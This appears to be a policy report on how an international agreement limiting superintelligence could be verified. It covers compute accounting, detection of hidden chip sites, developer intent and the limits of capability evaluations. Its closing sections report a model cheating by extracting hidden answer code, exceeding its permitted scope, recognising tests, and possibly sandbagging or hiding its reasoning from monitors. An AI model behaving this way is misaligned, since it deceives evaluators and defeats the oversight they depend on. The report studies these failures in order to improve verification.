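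By a rough calculation, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chip-hours in a data centre with 100,000 H100s to rule out a single training run at the main limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Such a data centre provides 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 98% of them, the remaining 2% is still enough for about 2.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, which is 25 times the limit.

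*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to verify compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors must check both that declared work is what the operator claims and that nobody is using known data centres, hidden ones or scattered chips for undeclared work. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough for both checks.

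| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected records of their own activity | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the declared work with the total computing that the sensors indicate | Needs development |
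| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and interception | Already exists, and may not need the other country's consent |

The layers that are ready depend on people, and Baker and colleagues don't know how well they would work. A whistleblower programme is more likely to succeed if many people know about the violation and some are disloyal. The technical layers could eventually leave less room for error, but determined governments could probably evade them until researchers make much more progress. The study found a plausible solution to every technical problem it identified, which is a reason for optimism, but many of those solutions are still theoretical.

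Using several methods together should help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Combining methods works best when they fail for unrelated reasons. A government that controls the electricity company, the data centre and the staff's passports might be able to defeat several at once.

Estimates of how long verification technology would take to develop are fairly consistent. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), estimates that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to install monitoring hardware and build a shared data centre for confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of tamper-resistant monitor in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips.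 Most of the other methods they examine would need years of research. Until those methods are ready, Scher and Thiergart would compensate by giving inspectors more physical access.

Of the arrangements discussed here, only their third aim would let one country directly measure the ability of another's unreleased model without obtaining its weights. A secure area on the chip could run tests that both sides had approved, without revealing the weights to the foreign testers or the full tests to the developer. Current chips may not be secure enough to stop a government that wanted to cheat, and the tests might be inadequate.

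### Would anyone find a hidden project?

Parshall calculates how a country could find undeclared AI chips through its electricity network. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, and uses about as much electricity as 20 American homes. If the site has its own meter, its steady consumption day and night will probably reveal it, because most businesses use much less at night. In one sample of buildings with an average load above 50 kW, fewer than 1% were as steady.

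Electricity companies have found loads like this before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that many of these used about as much power as a 16-chip site. The utility compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%. However, the growers had no government helping them hide the theft.

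Chips are much harder to spot inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so inspectors would have to visit some factories in person. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network would require roughly as many visits as there are workplace safety inspections in the United States, about 30,000 a year.

Inspectors need to find only one hidden site. If a developer hid chips at 50 of 10,000 possible locations, inspectors choosing at random would need to visit about 580 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all the chips were at a single location, the same chance would require 9,500 visits, but a site that large would be easier to find in other ways. Parshall estimates that performing 10^27 operations at one site in two years would take about 20,000 H100s. They would use around 32 MW, and only about fifty industrial sites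 in the United States are large enough to mask that power use.

Parshall's target for discovery is also two years, because better chips and methods would overtake a project that took longer. But the study covers the American grid and leaves out off-grid sites. It also assumes that someone can get the data and order inspections. A government could use these methods to find a private company breaking domestic law, but to find a foreign government's project, it would need that government to hand over accurate grid data and open its factories to inspectors.

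The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how much a government could hide under an agreement. In its July 2026 scenario, the United States and China place almost all AI chips in data centres that both can audit. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of relevant computing power is already in large data centres that countries could declare. They also report that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

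The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later. A reader quotes both figures in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. The forecasters give a hidden project less than a 10% chance of both escaping detection and progressing fast enough to succeed, according to a passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

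Much of their confidence comes from the second condition. They estimate that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about sixfold. If the same ratio applied to a second tenfold cut, a project with 1% of the computing power would progress about 36 times more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, says the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

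However, even a small share of the world's computing power could be a great deal. In less than three weeks, 1.5 million H100s working together at 40% utilisation could perform as many operations as Epoch's highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training. Spreading the chips across many sites would slow them down somewhat. The forecast that a hidden project would fall behind therefore depends on the assumptions that superintelligence requires far more computing or research than today's best models and that the project wouldn't learn better methods from everyone else.

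The forecasters say they are very uncertain, and their intuitions about hidden projects differed. They also assume that the United States enforces the agreement competently and that both countries control where new chips go. Judging by current smuggling estimates, chips would be much harder to track without those controls. *Plan A* assumes investigators could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, whereas perhaps a third of China's current computing power arrived illegally.

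### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors also have to ask whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can measure declared uranium or plutonium, but it also has to look for material the country never mentioned. Parshall applies the same distinction to chips. Even if inspectors verified every declared data centre, they would still know nothing about one the country had left out.

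The best nuclear precedent for AI is controlling a scarce ingredient. AI developers need chips that very few factories can produce, much as bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Monitoring these companies should be much easier than searching every large building in the world, but it would not cover chips they have already sold.

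Baker and colleagues also draw the lesson that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. If a country kept inspectors out of a suspicious building, its rivals could respond without first proving what was inside. But the refusal would not show how capable the project's AI was.

In other ways, AI training is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces, sometimes long after the work has stopped. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses these swipe samples as an example of a past improvement in detection. Training a model leaves no such residue, and the same chips can serve customers and train a model on the same day. Someone can then copy the trained model onto a few disks.

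AI inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller sites, because the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year. The IAEA's benchmark for a possible nuclear bomb is 8 kg of plutonium, and better software doesn't reduce that amount.

Inspections can also end. The START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran less than three years after joining it. If an AI agreement collapsed, each country would have to rely on satellites and human sources again, though it would at least know where the other's declared chips had been when inspections ended.

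## What does a developer's intent reveal?

Satellite images and chip counts are evidence of a developer's capability, or what it could do. Intelligence analysts distinguish capability from intent, or what the developer plans to do. A country's leaders can decide to invade, or change their minds, much faster than the country can double its armoured divisions. Military planners therefore often prepare for whatever a rival could do and treat its intentions as unknowable.

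Judging by capability works well for equipment with few uses, such as a missile submarine. But a data centre with 100,000 chips could be serving a chatbot, training a frontier model or doing both. If a government judged by capability alone, it would have to treat every large AI company as a superintelligence project. Evidence of intent could narrow the list. Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme also need such evidence, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

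The Chinese developer DeepSeek would be near the top of a list of suspects based on intent, but well down a list based on chips. In May 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told potential investors at a closed meeting that the company worked only on the main path to AGI. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm it (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an institution that had invested in the company vouched for it to China's National Business Daily (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Liang also said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips (excerpts in 凤凰网科技, 2026, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*). If those are H100s running at 40% utilisation, they would need nearly four years to match Epoch's highest estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

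### What developers say they want

American developers have been open about their goals. Kolt quotes a June 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was creating a laboratory to pursue superintelligence. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described using AI to produce the next generation of AI. Altman's target for fully automating that work is 2028. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and it is essentially the chain of improvement that Good predicted in 1965. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement.

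Chinese developers talk more about AGI than about superintelligence. After surveying their recent statements, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that they were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take AGI seriously as a goal but not yet superintelligence. Many also mean something different by AGI. Qian finds that Chinese researchers often picture a human-level intelligence that learns by acting in the physical world, probably through robots, and expect it to take longer than American executives do. That view suits China, which has a large robotics industry and too few chips.

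However, the difference in vocabulary can hide similar plans, and an analyst who searched Chinese statements only for "superintelligence" could miss them. In Liang's roadmap, models first learn to keep learning after training, then become able to do almost everything people can, including developing their own successors. Useful robots come only after that. Many Americans would call the second stage the beginning of superintelligence. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026). In March, the head of Xiaomi's model team told an audience of policymakers and investors that there was already an "actionable path" to "self-evolution". In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The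 Last AI Built by Humans", which CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes as a plan for AI to improve without human intervention.

Specialists disagree about how to read the Chinese evidence. In interviews for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said that Chinese firms were more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve many industries, and that China's leaders don't judge each advance by whether AGI is close. Both could be right, since Chorzempa was describing companies and Sheehan was mainly describing the government.

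### Statements that bring in money

Developers can profit from announcing an ambitious goal. Critics have dismissed Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement as marketing hype, and Liang was speaking to people he hoped would invest. In July, Tang sent Zhipu's staff a letter making fully self-training models a priority for the next two years. Two days earlier, the company had sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares (字母榜, *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*, 2026). Zhipu's shares defied a slump in Chinese technology stocks as the press reported the letter (Jiang, *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, 2026).

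A company's statement that it is pursuing superintelligence can be weak evidence even if it is true, because companies that aren't seriously pursuing it may say the same. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is serious, and the company then announces that it is pursuing superintelligence. If 90% of serious developers would say so, but 60% of the others would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 27%. If just 5% of the others would say so, the ratio is 18 and the chance rises to 82%. These percentages are invented, but the first case seems closer to the AI industry of 2026.

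Actions that cost the developer money are more convincing. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, more than any other investor. He also told investors at a closed-door meeting that DeepSeek charged less than it could and had made little effort to profit from the users who rushed to it in 2025. A founder who cared only about short-term profit would probably have behaved differently. But Liang also called this restraint a commercial calculation, giving up small gains now for a much larger one later. His investment might also simply be a good one, since DeepSeek was seeking new money in July at a valuation of about $71 billion.

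### Plans, staff and training tasks

A domestic regulator could look for better evidence inside the company, starting with what managers wrote when they approved a particular run. It could also check stated plans against budgets. Zhipu told investors that it would spend the proceeds of its share sale by the end of 2027, so someone with access to its accounts could see how much went to self-training and how much to products. A letter to staff is less reliable if the sender expects it to leak, and Tang's was in the press within days. Liang said that DeepSeek had never put its vision in writing, so an investigator there would depend more on messages, code and interviews.

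Hiring is easier to observe from outside, through job advertisements and researchers' public profiles. If a company stopped recruiting sales staff and hired dozens of people to automate AI experiments, its priorities would clearly have changed. But every leading developer wants such people, so hiring them doesn't distinguish a superintelligence project from an ordinary competitor.

The choice of training tasks is probably the most informative evidence about a single run. A developer that spends most of its reinforcement learning on tasks such as designing experiments, writing training code and inventing new model architectures is trying to build an AI researcher, even if it publicly claims otherwise. A regulator could measure the share of such tasks from the training logs, but a foreign intelligence service would need a source inside the developer.

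Even these tasks have ordinary commercial uses. Clark's *Import AI 482* describes AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for AI that writes efficient low-level code for Huawei's chips, as a step towards China's own form of AI self-improvement. It might be, but American export controls also give any Chinese company a good reason to want faster code for Huawei chips.

### Secrecy and state direction

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. The silence was informative because it was sudden and had few other plausible explanations.

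AI companies have many other reasons to stop publishing. They want to keep their methods from competitors, and governments may order them to stop. In July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). If DeepSeek stopped releasing its weights, the cause might be a new export rule. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. A government might keep a model secret because it was good at hacking, even if nobody believed it was superintelligent. Secrecy would be a stronger signal if one company suddenly stopped publishing while competitors under the same rules continued.

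A developer close to superintelligence may have the best reasons to keep quiet. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors, warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that the laboratories are vulnerable to sabotage. A government that believed either warning would hide its project. Companies facing a domestic ban would remove the word "superintelligence" from their websites before it took effect. Once developers face sabotage or prosecution, their silence is therefore weaker evidence that they aren't pursuing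 superintelligence. Statements made before the threat remain useful, but they gradually go out of date.

State direction matters because a government can supply chips, money and protection from investors who want profits. The evidence about China is contradictory. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the national government among those that share DeepSeek's goal of AGI. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised to "explore pathways" to AGI, which fits either view. China's national AI fund has invested in DeepSeek, but so have Tencent and the battery maker CATL, so the investment doesn't prove that the state is directing the work.

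Analysts can also read too much into official language. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) concluded that one of Xi's speeches on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions", although Xi hadn't used the term. By that standard, almost any ambitious speech about technology would be evidence of AGI ambitions. Qian warns against using mentions of AGI in official documents to measure China's determination, partly because researchers also influence the government. State-backed laboratories present their AGI research as part of the government's programme for applying AI to industry, and some of the scientists' ideas have later appeared in national plans.

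### Reaching superintelligence without aiming at it

A developer can build superintelligence without wanting to. Qian gives two examples of Chinese developers doing work similar to the American self-improvement projects without using the term. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of AI agents' work back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't think either was hiding its ambitions. Automating programming and research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI.

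Neither example is close to superintelligence, but both show how a company could get there through a series of ordinary business decisions. This is why the draft treaty presumes from the size of an unauthorised run that the developer is aiming for superintelligence. For the same reason, evidence of intent should count against a developer more than its absence counts in the developer's favour. A developer determined to build superintelligence will probably put additional chips into research even when selling services would be more profitable, and keep trying after a failed run, which makes success somewhat more likely. But not having that aim is a poor reason to clear a developer that already has the chips and is training models to do AI research.

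### Intent in court and in an intelligence estimate

A criminal court would need much more specific proof than an intelligence agency.

| | US criminal court | Intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intent | The defendant's | The project's or government's |
| At what time | When the alleged crime took place | Now and over the coming months |
| Standard | Beyond reasonable doubt | A probability, with a level of confidence |
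| Evidence | Only what the rules of evidence allow, and the defence can challenge it | Anything relevant, including intercepts and second-hand reports |
| Silence | Jurors may not hold a defendant's refusal to testify against them | Analysts may treat it as a weak indicator |

Much would depend on the state of mind a ban required. If prosecutors had to prove that building superintelligence was the defendant's purpose, an executive who only wanted to sell software could escape conviction despite knowing what the run would probably produce. If knowledge were enough, prosecutors could use the company's internal forecasts to convict the same executive. Altman's essay would be weak evidence in either case, because it describes a company's general aim and not a particular run. A training plan that named the target and listed the tasks would be much stronger evidence. Prosecutors could demand such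 a plan, because American companies, unlike individuals, have no right to withhold documents on the grounds that they are incriminating.

Congress could also make it a crime to attempt to build superintelligence. It would have to write this into the ban, because federal law has no general offence of attempt. Prosecutors would then usually have to prove that the defendant intended to build superintelligence and took a substantial step towards it, but not that the system was superintelligent. This would avoid the hardest technical question, but the case would depend almost entirely on intent.

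An intelligence agency could act on much less evidence than a prosecutor would need. American analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, and they can combine a leaked transcript, a change in hiring and a report from a source who will never be named in court. They could already use the DeepSeek transcript, giving it extra weight because an investor vouched for it. A prosecutor would first have to authenticate it, perhaps by calling someone who was at the meeting as a witness. The defence could then point out that Liang had talked about AGI, which a ban on superintelligence might not cover.

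## What can evaluation results show?

Evaluations, which give a model tasks and mark the results, are the most direct evidence an assessor can get of what the model can do. Budgets, job advertisements and training plans can show what its developer wants it to do. Evaluations work well for ranking models or comparing them with ordinary professionals, but much less well for measuring how far a model surpasses people, which a verdict on superintelligence requires.

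### How a government tests a model

In April 2026 CAISI, the testing office in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI's May account shows how such a test works (CAISI, 2026).

Testers first need access to the model. Because the weights of DeepSeek's model were public, CAISI could run it on rented chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result.

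The testers then choose tasks. CAISI used nine sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the list in advance, so it couldn't pick the tests on which the Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, did worst. Two of the nine sets were not public, which matters because a model may have seen public questions and their answers during training. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

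To elicit the model's capabilities, CAISI let it reason for as long as its settings allowed, gave it tools, and set a budget of 500,000 or a million tokens on the tests that required it to work as an agent. CAISI controlled budgets and tools across all the models, which makes the comparison fair, but a developer willing to spend more might get better results.

CAISI scored 35 models with a formula much like the one Ho and colleagues applied to benchmark scores. The formula gives each model one ability score and each task one difficulty score. After rescaling, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

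CAISI's scale compares models only with other models. An assessor looking for superintelligence also needs a human baseline, which is slow and expensive to produce. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the same tasks as the models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals are skilled but new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who works on the project every day. They are also not the best in the world, and the choice of human comparator matters as much here as in the definitions.

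### What the American and British institutes have published

CAISI assessed three Chinese models between April and July 2026: DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (listed by NIST, CAISI's parent agency) and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It tested Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's launch.

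In one test, the model had to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. In the other test, the model had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and had been deliberately built with a way in.

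American models appear in these documents mainly for comparison. The US government's process for measuring their hacking ability is classified. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests that began in November 2023. The UK government says the institute tests leading systems before and after release. In 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. These publications help track particular dangers, but they contain no judgement about superintelligence.

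### What the hardest tests have found

Private organisations have tested a wider range of abilities. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do unaided. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, since a model usually finishes them much faster than a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's results using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every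 3.6 months.

The working week is a rough figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the previous set of tasks, which included 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April that the range of plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analyst treated the data, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's figure.

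Equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally hard for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model has passed human experts at part of AI research. Each of its eight tasks is a fixed research problem. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The coding agent is the same for every model. Models are scored on how little computing they need to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

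The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be slight or very large. Sherburn recruited only 24 experts, or about three per task, and a wider search might have found better ones. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, the models' final scores show no such acceleration. An assessor could use the same experiment to argue that progress has sped up sharply or that it hasn't.

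Models do worse when nobody can define success in advance. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reported early evidence that AI could not yet do so. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reported that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly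 fail to choose better questions.

Benchmarks can therefore make a model look much more capable than it is in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has measured in its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as those Google has measured in its own.

Models can also fail at tasks that are easy for people. The ARC-AGI test, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, requires a model to learn new skills from visual problems it didn't see in training. On the newest version, the best model had scored 30.2% by 24 July 2026, while people generally score close to 100%, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. In September the foundation's Greg Kamradt called GPT-6 Astra the best model it had ever tested, in a comment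 OpenAI published, so the gap has probably narrowed.

Such failures help an assessor rule out superintelligence. A system that can't design a useful evaluation, or that loses to ordinary people at visual puzzles, doesn't outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. On the published results, today's public models aren't superintelligent by the Future of Life Institute's definition. An assessor could be fairly confident of this if the models were showing their full ability.

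### The ceiling problem

A test can rule out superintelligence much more easily than it can confirm it. People who write an ordinary exam have to know the answers, so they can only set questions that some person can solve. A model that gets everything right has reached the level of the people who wrote the exam, but it would get the same score whether it was slightly better than them or vastly better.

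Under CAISI's scoring formula, test scores quickly become less informative as models surpass leading experts. Suppose a test has 50 questions, and a leading expert has an even chance of solving each one. A model 400 points above the expert would solve about 91% and make four or five mistakes. A model 800 points above would solve 99%, and one 1,200 points above would solve 99.9%. The last two would probably both get full marks, although the stronger one would have ten times the other's odds of solving any harder problem. Scores are already approaching the maximum in mathematics, where GPT-5.5 got 100%, 96% and 99% on the three tests that CAISI used in April.

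Harder questions raise the highest level of ability a test can measure, but only to that of the best specialists. According to Live Science, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very demanding tasks as a test of AGI, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even passing them would show only that a model equals the best humans, and prize committees can take decades to recognise a discovery.

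Scores also lack a natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a huge rise in real ability, or the reverse. If one model outscores another, it is probably better, but the scores don't establish how much better. CAISI's points do correspond to the odds of solving a task, but only for tasks like those in its tests. An assessor can't extend the scale upwards to mark where superintelligence begins.

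The problem is worse where people have to judge the answers. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers strongly agreed. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Poor judgement is the most likely explanation for the model's low score, but a model with much better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

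*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' research proposals with what scientists went on to publish, instead of using human graders. The models had access only to literature up to 2025, and the researchers checked more than 90,000 of their proposals against work from 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. But the test would also have counted a brilliant idea as a miss if it matched no scientist's work from 2026.

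### Partial ways round the ceiling

Testers can measure speed or cost instead of correctness. TasteVal's multiplier could rise from 2.3 to 100 without hitting a ceiling, because a model can always reach the expert's result with less computing. Longer tasks also leave more room for improvement, but someone has to measure how long people take to do them. If METR's horizon is now about 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a full working year in about 20 months. METR would then have to pay people to spend a year on each task to get a human baseline.

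An assessor could also have models compete against each other. Chess programs have ratings hundreds of points above any human's because they play each other, and a program that beats a superhuman program must be even better. Models could similarly compete by attacking and defending computer networks. This method works well for contests with a clear winner, but not for most scientific or political judgement.

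A computer can sometimes check answers that no person could have produced. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof whether or not any mathematician could have found it. Testers can also create problems of almost unlimited difficulty. For example, they can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask a model to recover them from the result, and a computer can do both the multiplication and the checking almost instantly. But a model that succeeded might have found just one clever method. Deep Blue was superhuman only at chess, and a model could similarly be superhuman at every task a computer can check and still be poor at diplomacy.

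Open research problems are more convincing tests because capable people have already tried and failed to solve them. AI systems have now solved several famous ones in mathematics, and Epoch AI maintains a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and testers can use each one only once. A system's failure isn't very informative either, since the problem might have no solution. A regulator would therefore want a large collection, and would still learn mostly about mathematics and related fields.

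Forecasting contests cover more subjects. Testers score forecasts against later events, so they don't need to know the answers in advance, and the model can't have seen them in training. An assessor could enter models alongside professional forecasters and compare their results on the same questions.

Chance limits what these contests can show. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% probability. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and expect a score of 0.21, while someone who said 60% would expect 0.22. An assessor would need more than 300 such questions to distinguish that difference from luck. A superhuman forecaster might therefore finish only a little ahead of a very good human.

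### Why a low score proves little

High scores can be misleading if the model has seen the answers or found a way to cheat, but low scores can be misleading for many more reasons.

The simplest reason evaluation results can understate a model's abilities is poor elicitation. When METR changed its testing software, it compared the old and new versions on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Two of the five models tested did significantly better with the old version. METR's staff are experienced and had no reason to understate the results. A rushed government team working with an unfamiliar model could do much worse.

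Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. A model that refuses to write an attack on a computer network will fail a hacking test even if it could write one. For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which required the developers' cooperation.

Sometimes testers can't tell which score to believe. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't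 far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable, but the same reasoning would be much less reliable for a model that broke the trend.

GPT-5.6 Sol also showed substantial awareness that it was in a test environment, and a model that can recognise a test could behave differently in one. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that UK AISI found models can sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompt them to. The finding doesn't show that models would choose to do this unprompted. But an assessor can't assume that a superintelligent system never would, and such a system would presumably be better at it.

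Testers have some ways to look for deliberate underperformance. METR (2025) read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of it and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about the model's development. Both methods depend on the developer. If a company had trained its model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the reasoning would be poor evidence. METR credited OpenAI for avoiding training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, because such training adds pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

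Better test results can increase uncertainty. In September, OpenAI reported how often its models exceeded their permitted scope in a test where tasks were difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Three months earlier, METR had warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's improvement may well be real, but an assessor would also see a score of zero if the model had learned to avoid detection.

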